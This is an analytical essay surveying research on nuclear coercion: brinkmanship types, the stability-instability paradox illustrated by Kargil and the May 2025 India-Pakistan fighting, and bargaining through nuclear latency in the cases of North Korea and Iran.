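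Conventional forces may explain some of the results instead. *Threading the Needle* (2025) examines how nuclear powers use conventional forces to threaten each other, as they often have. During the Berlin crises, Khrushchev warned an American visitor that he would answer each new American division in Germany with two of his own. If such a threat works, researchers using a dataset of nuclear crises may wrongly attribute its success to nuclear weapons. The dispute over arsenal size has also continued. Most contributors to RJISSF's *Roundtable 16 33* welcomed James Lebovic's *The False Promise of Nuclear Superiority*, in which he sides with Kroenig's opponents.

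### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

In 2019 the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued that nuclear crises follow several different logics, though researchers had been looking for one. They used two features to sort crises into four types, only one of which is brinkmanship.

One feature is whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A state with a small, exposed arsenal may fear losing it to an attack, while a state with a large one may hope to destroy most of the enemy's weapons before they can be launched. Some states also plan to use nuclear weapons early to make up for weak conventional forces. The other feature is how well leaders can control escalation. Firm command over the weapons, clear red lines and reliable communication all help, but fighting close to nuclear forces makes control harder.

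| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little incentive to go first** | Stability-instability: Doklam, 2017 | Brinkmanship: Cuba, 1962 |
| **Strong incentive to go first** | Staircase: Kargil, 1999 | Firestorm: a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

Bell and Macdonald distinguish four kinds of nuclear crisis. When there is little risk of nuclear war, as when Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other on the Himalayan plateau of Doklam, they expect the conventional balance to decide the outcome. In a brinkmanship crisis, nobody wants to fire first, but events may get out of hand, so the more resolute side should win. In a staircase crisis, the danger is that one side will deliberately use nuclear weapons. Pakistan threatened to do so during its 1999 war with India over Kargil, and India kept its forces on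 its own side of the line dividing Kashmir. Nuclear superiority should matter most in a firestorm crisis, where a nuclear attack could come early, either deliberately or by accident.

They expect the safest type to be the most common, because governments will enter such crises over minor issues. An average over all crises would then include many in which nuclear weapons had little effect on the result. This could explain why different samples give different answers.

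Bell and Macdonald's scheme is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. The American nuclear lead in 1962 was so large that one might expect an incentive to strike first. The Cuban crisis counts as brinkmanship only because Bell and Macdonald also consider whether leaders saw an advantage in striking first, which outsiders can rarely know during a crisis. Dividing twenty crises among four types would also leave about five of each, too few for a statistical test. The scheme is mainly useful as a warning that a success rate for "nuclear crises" may be a poor guide to brinkmanship.

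### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

Russia has made the longest recent series of nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. When Vladimir Putin launched the full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". American officials saw no large change in their activity, so in Schelling's terms Putin had announced a higher risk without doing much to create one.

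NATO did not send troops to fight in Ukraine and refused to enforce a no-fly zone there, and the danger of war with a nuclear power was a central reason. This is the best candidate for a case in which Putin's nuclear warnings worked. But President Biden had ruled out sending American troops in December 2021, before these warnings. Russia's possession of thousands of nuclear weapons probably did more to keep NATO out than Putin's statements about them.

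Russia's nuclear warnings may have slowed the supply of weapons to Ukraine. The United States and its allies sent long-range rocket launchers in 2022, promised Western tanks in January 2023, and delivered F-16 fighters only in 2024. Washington let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia in November 2024, after refusing for months. Fear of escalation was one reason for these delays, along with training, limited stocks and domestic politics. The allies eventually took each step they had been avoiding, but they did so gradually, which let them see how Moscow reacted before taking the next.

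Threats aimed at Ukraine itself achieved less. In September 2022 Putin said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that this was "not a bluff". He then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Ukraine kept attacking Russian forces there, and in November it retook Kherson, the capital of one of the regions. American officials had feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if its army there collapsed, and had warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, but Russia withdrew its troops instead. The officials feared a deliberate order from a losing leader, which resembles Bell and Macdonald's staircase model more than brinkmanship.

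Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. That November, Putin approved a policy that loosened Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons, and Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro. Ukraine continued its strikes, and in June 2025 its drones destroyed bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Finland and Sweden had also joined NATO despite Russian warnings.

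Each threat that Russia did not carry out made the next one easier to discount. The earlier threats may still have been serious, since Western governments had avoided fighting Russia directly, the act most likely to provoke a nuclear response.

### Keeping and taking

These studies offer weak evidence that nuclear threats can make an opponent give something up. The low success rate Sechser and Fuhrmann found fits Russia's experience in Ukraine. In the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known apparent success, the United States also had a conventional force ready to invade and made a secret concession over its missiles in Turkey. These cases don't rule out that such threats can work, but a government planning to rely on them has few good precedents.

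The evidence for deterrence is harder to interpret, because a successful threat leaves no event to count. Suppose 100 governments consider attacking a nuclear state's territory. Ninety decide against it, ten attack, and five of those succeed. A dataset of crises would include only the ten attacks, so it would show the nuclear state keeping its territory half the time, although it did so in 95 of the 100 cases. Researchers can't observe the 90 decisions not to attack, and some of those governments might have decided the same way without a nuclear threat.

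The failures we can observe suggest that nuclear weapons protect a state best against attacks that threaten its survival. They give less protection to distant troops, occupied land or a border district, where a nuclear response would do the state far more harm than the loss would. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, mainly to recover land they had lost in 1967. None of the three had its own nuclear weapons at the time, and none was trying to conquer its opponent's homeland. Ukraine's move into Kursk was also limited.

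## Fighting below the nuclear threshold: the stability-instability paradox

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that the safer two rivals feel from all-out nuclear war, the freer they are to fight at lower levels. For example, if nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its border posts, its rivals may feel free to fight over the posts. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) traces the argument to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart in 1956. The argument later became associated with the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who discussed it in a 1965 essay without using the name.

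Snyder reasoned that if neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, they would be less inhibited about starting a conventional war, and perhaps even about using a few nuclear weapons. But he also gave the opposite argument, that a small war can grow step by step, and fear of this may deter small attacks too. He thought the first effect was probably stronger, but he qualified this heavily.

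Robert Jervis gave the best-known statement of the paradox in 1984, writing that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence. He later put more weight on Snyder's qualification that a secure second-strike capability makes a deliberate all-out attack senseless but doesn't guarantee that a limited war will stay limited.

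### Two reasons to fight a small war

The paradox can be read in two ways. On what could be called the ceiling reading, all-out war is so unthinkable that lower-level fighting is safe. On the brinkmanship reading, lower-level fighting is useful because it might spread, and the other side may give way to prevent that. Both readings predict small wars between nuclear states, but they differ on who starts them and how.

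| | Ceiling reading | Brinkmanship reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Why a small attack is attractive** | It will probably stay small | It might grow |
| **Who gains from starting one** | Mainly the side with stronger conventional forces | Possibly the weaker side too |
| **What the attacker does about the danger** | Keeps it low and explains the limits of the attack | Keeps it visible |
| **Effect of better control over escalation** | More fighting | Less leverage, so less reason to fight |

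The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that the brinkmanship reading fits South Asia. Pakistan is weaker than India and wants to change the status quo in Kashmir. If there were no risk of nuclear war, India could answer a Pakistani attack with its full conventional strength. Some risk of nuclear war holds India back, which makes it safer for Pakistan to attack.

In Kroenig and Trager's own model, which follows the ceiling reading, a state that could destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike would be tempted to do so once fighting began. The rival would expect this and want to fire first, so both avoid even a conventional war. If each has a secure second strike, neither has this temptation, and they can fight a conventional war. But Kroenig and Trager concede that the result can reverse if nuclear war starts by chance instead of by choice, because the stronger side may then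 hold back and embolden the weaker one.

The ceiling reading also implies, awkwardly, that a government could prevent small wars by making its rival's nuclear forces slightly insecure. Rovner (2020), in *Give Instability a Chance?*, traces this idea, called "optimum instability", to a late Cold War RAND report. For this to work, the rival must worry enough to be careful but not so much that it lashes out. Rovner doubts that anyone could find that point, since they would have to read foreign leaders' fears accurately as they changed. A leader who fears enemies at home might also respond to the pressure by escalating.

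### More force, more risk

Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* makes the paradox more precise by letting a challenger choose how much military force to use. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning but makes nuclear escalation more likely. Powell calls the strategic balance less stable when this trade-off is steeper.

A simplified example, not Powell's own, shows the effect. Suppose an attacker's chance of winning a prize worth 1 equals the share of its army that it uses, *f*. Disaster is worth −20 to it. The risk of disaster is *sf*², where *s* is the risk if it uses its whole army, so using half the army creates a quarter of that risk. The attacker's average result is *f* − 20*sf*². This is highest at *f* = 1/(40*s*), or at *f* = 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

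| Risk of disaster at full force (*s*) | Share of the army that pays best | Risk the attacker then runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.25% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 1.25% | 100% | 1.25% |

When *s* falls from 10 to 2.5 percent, any given level of force carries a quarter of the risk. The attacker responds by using four times as much force, which quadruples the risk it runs. Further reductions in *s* do lower the risk, because the attacker then has no more troops to add. The exact figures depend on risk growing with the square of force.

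In Powell's model, high-level conflict is less likely and low-level conflict more likely when the trade-off is steeper and the nuclear balance therefore less stable. This supports Snyder's worry that a stable balance permits larger conventional wars, but not the broader claim that stability produces more fighting of every kind.

The challenger also uses less force when the defender is likely to have more resolve. A resolute defender won't back down early, so the challenger is exposed for longer to any danger its use of force creates. The challenger therefore needs a kind of force that achieves something without adding much risk. *Threading the Needle* argues that states can successfully threaten nuclear-armed opponents only if they have such an option.

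### When fighting harder is safer

In Powell's model, adding force always adds risk, while Schram lets extra force reduce the risk by shortening the war. In his model, a defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to challenge it, and the defender then fights or gives in. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

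*n* / (*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

The parameter *n* measures how readily fighting turns nuclear by accident, and *α* measures how quickly armies of a given strength settle a war. With *n* = 0.4 and *α* = 1, the chance of a nuclear accident is about 9 percent if the sides are evenly matched. It falls to about 3.5 percent if either side has a 90 percent chance of winning. A defender who wants to avoid a nuclear accident may therefore send a very large force or a very small one.

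Nuclear danger has a mixed effect on how strong a defender must be to deter an attack. The challenger has to find war too costly, and the defender has to be willing to fight. Danger helps with the challenger but makes the defender less willing. Suppose that *α* is 1, fighting costs each side 10 per unit of time, and nuclear danger adds another 6. Schram's equations then give these results:

| Value of the prize to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs without nuclear danger | With nuclear danger |
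|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | 75% |

Nuclear danger thus makes a valuable prize easier to defend and a minor one harder. Schram suggests this is why nuclear danger helped the West protect Germany but would have been little use in Vietnam. Overall, he finds that more nuclear danger leads to fewer wars, though sometimes this is because the defender gives in.

Schram's paper offers two cases but no dataset or statistical estimates. In 1956 the Soviet Union sent about 30,000 troops into Hungary and crushed the revolution in eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans may not have had time to intervene. In August 2019 India ended the autonomy of its part of Kashmir and sent in at least 40,000 more soldiers and police, which left Pakistan few ways to respond.

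These cases fit the idea that overwhelming force discourages a challenge, though any government has other reasons to end a revolt quickly. They don't show whether a short, violent war between nuclear powers is safer than a restrained one, because no such war took place. The model covers only disputes in which neither side's survival is at stake, and in it only the defender can arm. It also leaves out the risk of a very heavy opening attack provoking a nuclear response, which Schram says future research should explore.

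### Counting the clashes

Researchers have used statistics to test whether nuclear states have more small conflicts. In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Pairs in which both had them were far less likely to go to war but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the paradox predicts.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015 with different statistical methods and found neither effect. They pointed out that earlier results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. An estimate that large is suspect because wars are rare and there have been few pairs of nuclear states. If war broke out on average once every thousand pair-years (a pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year), there would be a 54 percent chance of seeing no war in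 624 pair-years, even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

Bell and Miller found more low-level disputes when only one side had nuclear weapons. They thought this was because states take on wider interests after getting the bomb, not because they use it as a shield for aggression.

Kroenig and Trager tested a claim closer to Snyder's. They looked only at pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons, rather than comparing nuclear states with others. Their data covered 1950 to 1992 and included 624 yearly observations. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a military dispute in 10 percent of years, compared with 4 percent for unstable pairs. The result held under two other definitions of stability.

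After adjusting for trade, distance and other factors, Kroenig and Trager estimate that the yearly chance of a dispute is about 950 percent higher for an average stable pair than for an average unstable one. Both chances are very small, at an estimated 0.5 percent and 0.05 percent, and their margins of error are wide and overlap. The unadjusted comparison, in which disputes are about two and a half times as common among stable pairs, is a better guide to what they observed.

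Cause and effect may also run the other way, because enemies have more reason than friends to build missiles that can reach each other. Kroenig and Trager got a similar result when they repeated the test without the main nuclear rivals, which eases this concern somewhat. But they could not control for alliances, and the disputes they counted range from verbal threats to war. Their data also don't distinguish clashes a government thought were safe from clashes it wanted to look dangerous, so the study can't show which of the two readings of the paradox is right.

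### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. The posts overlooked the road that supplied Indian forces farther north. Pakistan claimed the men were Kashmiri militants.

The operation risked a war that Pakistan would probably lose. Its planners seem to have expected that nuclear weapons would keep India from widening the fighting and that India would have to accept the loss of the posts, which is the ceiling reading. Kapur thought they also hoped the danger of nuclear war would bring other governments into the Kashmir dispute, a motive closer to brinkmanship.

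By staying on its own side of the line, India gave up the chance to cut the intruders' supply routes. Instead, Indian infantry attacked uphill against dug-in positions, and more than 500 Indian soldiers died in the war. India also prepared for a wider war in case this failed.

Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on July 4 and agreed to withdraw. According to Bruce Riedel, an aide who attended the meeting, President Clinton told Sharif that Pakistan's army might be preparing its nuclear missiles. Pakistani officials denied it. The danger had led the United States to intervene, but on India's side. Pakistan had little support abroad, and India was already retaking the peaks.

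Powell treats Kargil as an example of the restraint his model predicts. India used less force than it could have, and the risk of nuclear war was a reason to hold back. But India's restraint also won it American support, so fear of escalation may not have been the only motive.

### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the fighting that followed as the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil.

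The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the fighting. On May 7 India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, including two deep in the Pakistani province of Punjab, which it had not attacked since 1971. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan then apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. It claimed six, and evidence supports up to four. Attacking Pakistan's air defences first might have protected the planes, but it would also have killed soldiers and made escalation more likely. India faced Powell's trade-off, and it seems to have lost aircraft because it chose the less risky option.

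Over the next two nights, Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into India, though it publicly denied this. India attacked air-defence radars in response and said it was matching Pakistan's intensity. To Pakistanis who believed the denial, the Indian strikes looked like new attacks. Even those who didn't believe it might have thought that strikes on Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's largest cities, went beyond matching drones over smaller Indian cities.

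On the night of May 9–10, India hit at least eleven Pakistani military sites. One of them, the Nur Khan airbase near the capital, is just over a kilometre from the offices of the organization that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at Indian bases, apparently with little effect.

Both sides still observed limits. No piloted aircraft seems to have crossed the border, and neither army tried to seize territory. Ground troops exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, where more than 50 people died, and the navies did not join in. The total death toll appears to have been under 200.

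That morning Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting was planned. Around the same time, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was on the phone to Pakistan's army chief, and India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon. The Stimson Center says the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call. If so, Pakistan may have hinted at nuclear danger to bring in the Americans, as the brinkmanship reading suggests.

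American alarm, however, had begun before the strike on Nur Khan. Vice President JD Vance had called the conflict "none of our business" on May 8, but he phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, the next day after receiving worrying intelligence. Military pressure and American diplomacy both seem to have moved Pakistan towards a ceasefire, and Pakistan could also say that it had hit back. India could have continued but apparently decided that further strikes were not worth the cost and danger.

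*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. McClafferty concluded that the crisis mostly fits the ceiling reading, because both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. The strike on Nur Khan is the exception, because Pakistan could have seen it as preparation for an attack on its nuclear command, although former Indian officers told her it was not aimed at nuclear facilities. People who came through a crisis safely may also overstate how much control they had.

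Many Pakistani experts reject the idea that nuclear weapons leave room for conventional war. Pakistan's policy aims to deter such a war by warning that a large conventional attack could lead to nuclear use. These experts see Pakistan's response in May 2025 as proof that the warning still works. Modi drew the opposite lesson, saying that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would answer future terrorist attacks with force. One person McClafferty interviewed predicted that the next confrontation "will not start from zero".

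### When feeling safe raises the risk

India and Pakistan have each become more confident about how much fighting the other will tolerate, though they can't both be right. In the example of the attacker choosing how much of its army to use, even fully justified confidence increased the danger, because the attacker responded to the extra safety by using more force. Danger could also rise if leaders responded by fighting more often instead of harder. Three crises a decade, each with a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war, carry a larger total risk than one crisis with a 1 percent risk.

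Misplaced confidence is worse. Suppose the attacker believes that using its whole army carries a 2.5 percent risk of disaster, when the true risk is 10 percent. It will use the whole army and run the 10 percent risk. With accurate information, it would have used a quarter of its troops and run a 0.6 percent risk. Nine times out of ten there will be no disaster, and the attacker will probably conclude that its estimate was right.

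## Bargaining with the ability to build a bomb

India and Pakistan already had nuclear weapons when they fought at Kargil and in 2025, but a government can also bargain with a weapon it hasn't built. Nuclear latency is the ability to build a nuclear weapon soon without yet having one. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would make an atomic bomb if anyone attacked it, and said the choice depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann lists Argentina, Spain, Taiwan and Iran among the countries that have tried something similar. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), a talk about his book of that name, he counted 33 countries that have had the technology to make the material for a bomb, though only ten have ever built one.

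### Enrichment and breakout time

The hardest step in building a bomb is making the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. States get plutonium by reprocessing used reactor fuel. They usually make highly enriched uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion.

Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, so enrichment mostly means removing the other 993. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms and keeps all 7 uranium-235 atoms.

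| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms left | Work done towards weapons grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | None |
| 4% | Fuel for power stations | 175 | About 75% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 35 | Over 90% |
| 60% | The highest level Iran has stockpiled | 12 | About 99% |
| 90% | Weapons | 8 | 100% |

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A plant that needs a year if it starts with natural uranium would need about three months if it starts with uranium enriched to 4 percent, and less than a week if it starts with uranium enriched to 60 percent, provided it has enough of the material. Breakout time doesn't include building the weapon itself, which could take months longer.

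Getting to that position takes a long time. Fuhrmann reports that eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges and seven have succeeded. Those seven took an average of fifteen years to build a large plant, and Iran took twenty-one.

### Selling a promise not to build

A state that is able to build a bomb can threaten to do so and offer to stop in exchange for concessions. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), the political scientist Tristan Volpe describes several American allies that did this during the Cold War. Italy wanted more military help, and Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa. In 1975 the CIA predicted that such cases would become more common, as Volpe recounts in *Threatening Proliferation* (2018).

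The United States had reasons to make concessions. Even a few nuclear weapons would let a weak enemy limit what American forces could do to it, and an ally with its own bomb might draw the United States into a war. But concessions make sense only if the other state then keeps its promise not to build a bomb. Volpe argues that each step towards a bomb makes the threat to build one more believable but the promise to stop less so. A state with an advanced programme has to give up more to be convincing, and such a programme is difficult to reverse.

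Volpe therefore expects a state to have the most leverage in the middle of its progress toward a bomb, around the time it first becomes able to make fissile material. In the NPS Foundation interview *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he compares the relationship between capability and leverage to an upside-down U.

To illustrate with an example that is not Volpe's, suppose that the target would lose 10 units of value if another state got the bomb. The target should give up at most 10 units times the amount by which a deal lowers the chance of a bomb.

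| State's capability | Chance of a bomb if the target refuses | Chance of a bomb even if the target pays | Most the target should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 4 |
| High | 90% | 70% | 2 |

These percentages are invented, and the advanced state has less leverage only because its promise loses credibility faster than its threat gains it. If strict inspections cut the 70 percent to 20 percent, the advanced state could demand 7, more than the state in the middle. Volpe argues that such reassurance becomes harder to provide as a programme grows.

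His 2017 article tests the idea on South Korea, Japan and North Korea. Case studies can trace what officials were thinking, but three cases can't locate the boundaries of the middle zone very precisely. The target can also make threats. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn it that its whole security relationship with the United States was at stake.

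### Deterring an attack without a weapon

Volpe mostly studies compellence, while Fuhrmann asks whether latency can deter. He distinguishes three threats.

| Threat | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Proliferation:** if you challenge us, we will build nuclear weapons | It fails if others think the state will build them anyway | Egypt in 1961, warning Israel not to build a bomb |
| **Delayed attack:** if you attack us, we will build a bomb and use it | The attacker may win the war or destroy the programme first | Japan, which could build a bomb within about a year by a 1999 American estimate |
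| **Doubt:** we may already have a bomb | It gives a frightened rival a reason to strike | Iraq before the ground war of 1991 |

According to Fuhrmann, latency is most likely to deter when others know that the state can make fissile material, the stakes are high, and the state shows restraint by not racing to build a bomb. The stakes were low when Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, so Russia had little reason to fear that Japan would build a bomb in response. Latency also does little against a fast invasion. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in just over a month in 1939, too quickly for a country in Poland's position to finish a bomb.

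Fuhrmann tested the theory by comparing how pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations before and after one of them gained enrichment or reprocessing technology, using data from 1946 to 2010. If the new latent state showed restraint, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years. If it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 percent less similar. He also found that latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises. The voting results are only indirect evidence of leverage, since a rival can vote the same way without conceding anything.

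In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that other states were less likely to target latent states. *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, by Mehta and Whitlark, used a different research design and found no such protection from violent disputes. It also found that the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on latent states. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence" and would probably do Iran more harm than good.

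Fuhrmann's later work offers a way to reconcile these findings. Restrained latent states may benefit even if an average over all latent states doesn't show it. But restraint is hard to measure. Fuhrmann classified programmes by what the latent state was doing, and he acknowledges that officials in the same foreign government may disagree about the latent state's intentions. A government may attack a state because it wrongly believes that state has decided to build a bomb.

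### Why latency is different from brinkmanship

In brinkmanship, both sides face a present danger of disaster, which may happen even if neither chooses it. With latency, the ability to build a bomb, the danger arises only if one side later decides to build the weapon. The harm would fall mainly on that side's rivals, though the builder might face sanctions or isolation.

Schelling's boat-rocker gains leverage because he can't fully control the boat, but a state bargaining with its ability to build a bomb has to show that it can control its programme. Otherwise, other states have no reason to believe its promise to stop.

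The target also has time to remove the danger by force. Attacking a state with a secure second strike would cause the nuclear disaster the target wants to avoid, but a latent state can't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases from 1942 to 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor because its prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Iraq would otherwise soon have nuclear weapons.

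The earlier example changes if the target can attack. Suppose it loses 3 by attacking and the other state still has a 30 percent chance of building a bomb, for a total expected loss of 6. Against the state in the middle, the target expects to lose only 5 if it refuses to pay, so it won't attack and may still pay up to 4 for a deal. Against the advanced state, it expects to lose 9 if it refuses and 7 even with a free deal, because that state's promise is so weak. The target's best option is then to attack, and the advanced state gets nothing.

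Bargaining with the ability to build a bomb can overlap with brinkmanship, because each step towards a bomb may also raise the risk of a war that neither side wants. That shared risk could frighten the opponent into a deal. But a weak state usually has more to lose from such a war, so the risk may put more pressure on it than on its opponent.

### North Korea's deal and its bomb

In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The following spring it removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its Yongbyon reactor. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing the site. The CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons, which may have influenced some officials as they weighed an attack, according to *U.S. Allies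 and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025).

Former president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea in June 1994 and helped revive the talks. That October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and promised to dismantle them eventually. In return, the United States agreed to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and arrange the construction of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

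*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) treats this as successful bargaining at a low level of latency. North Korea could make plutonium, which made its threat believable, but it had not gone so far that restraint meant giving up too much. The energy supplies also made its promise more credible, because the regime's survival depended on them for a time.

The freeze lasted eight years. Fuel deliveries often came late, and the international consortium never finished the reactors. In 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about a secret enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It agreed in 2007 to disable its plants at Yongbyon, but Volpe argues that by then it was reluctant to make the sacrifices that a convincing promise required. It tested another weapon in 2009.

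North Korea had used its latency to win a deal, but latency did not make the deal last. North Korea also had unusual protection against a preventive attack, because its artillery could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital. An American president who considered bombing Yongbyon had to fear a major war even if North Korea had no bomb.

### Iran from the 2015 agreement to war

In August 2002 other governments and the public learned about Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz. A former spokesman for Iran's negotiators later said that Iran responded by "turning threats into opportunities", seeking concessions in return for cooperation. Years of sanctions and talks followed.

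Under a July 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and its enriched uranium stockpile to 300 kilograms, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and accepted extensive inspections. In return, it got relief from sanctions and kept some enrichment. Many of the limits would expire after ten or fifteen years. The agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time to about a year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *The Next North Korea?*

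The deal showed that a state with an advanced nuclear programme could still make a credible promise. Volpe, writing that year, thought Iran could reassure its opponents only by making large concessions at the start in return for modest rewards. The sanctions relief was valuable, but it mostly restored what Iran had lost because of the programme.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. These steps increased the pressure on Washington but made a new promise harder to believe. By late 2023, according to the Wisconsin Project, better centrifuges had made it nearly impossible to restore the one-year breakout time, and Iran had enough material, if enriched further, for at least five weapons.

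Before the attacks of June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs, since the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one.

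Two months before those attacks, Fuhrmann wrote that Iran had the technology for a latent deterrent but that its intentions were the problem, because some American and Israeli officials believed it was set on building a bomb. He still thought Iran might deter an attack if it could convince others that enough of its equipment and uranium would survive one.

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and their aircraft struck nuclear facilities.

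### Where the programme and the talks stand

By November 2026 most of the large-scale fighting had stopped, but the United States was still blockading Iranian ports and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had not returned to normal. Inspectors could not verify how much of Iran's enriched uranium had survived the 2025 attacks or where it was. On December 7 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged plants, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

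Accounts of the negotiations conflict. On November 11, RFE/RL quoted Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of its enriched material. He also denied that any talks were taking place. Four days later, Iran's foreign ministry said that it had held no recent nuclear talks and did not plan to reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

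But webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on November 21 that talks had stalled over the stockpile. The same day, El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister would accept a deal that kept the uranium in Iran and reflected the country's needs. Both demands conflict with Washington's conditions. Iran may be using mediators while denying that formal talks are taking place. PressTV and Sputnik are Iranian and Russian state outlets, so they also have reasons to make Tehran look firm.

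### Did latency fail, or did Iran go too far?

Iran's latency failed as a deterrent in both 2025 and 2026. It was more useful in bargaining, since it helped win the 2015 agreement and the United States still wants the uranium. Perry World House judged in 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme or force Iran to negotiate it away had not yet succeeded. But Iran has endured sanctions, a blockade and two wars while keeping the programme. Some of its present leverage also comes from the Strait of Hormuz rather than uranium.

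The sequence fits Volpe's argument, because Iran got a deal when its programme was smaller and suffered attacks after it had enriched uranium to 60 percent. But other changes could have led to war even if Iran had stopped at a lower level of enrichment. The United States had abandoned the first deal before Iran broke the limits, and in 2024 Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, which made an attack less risky.

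If there is a point beyond which latency stops working, it depends on more than technology. For decades Japan has had the means to make a bomb quickly, and nobody has attacked its nuclear plants. Iran's difficulty was that its enemies didn't believe it would stop short of a weapon. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building one, so restraint may offer little protection if an attacker doubts that it will last.

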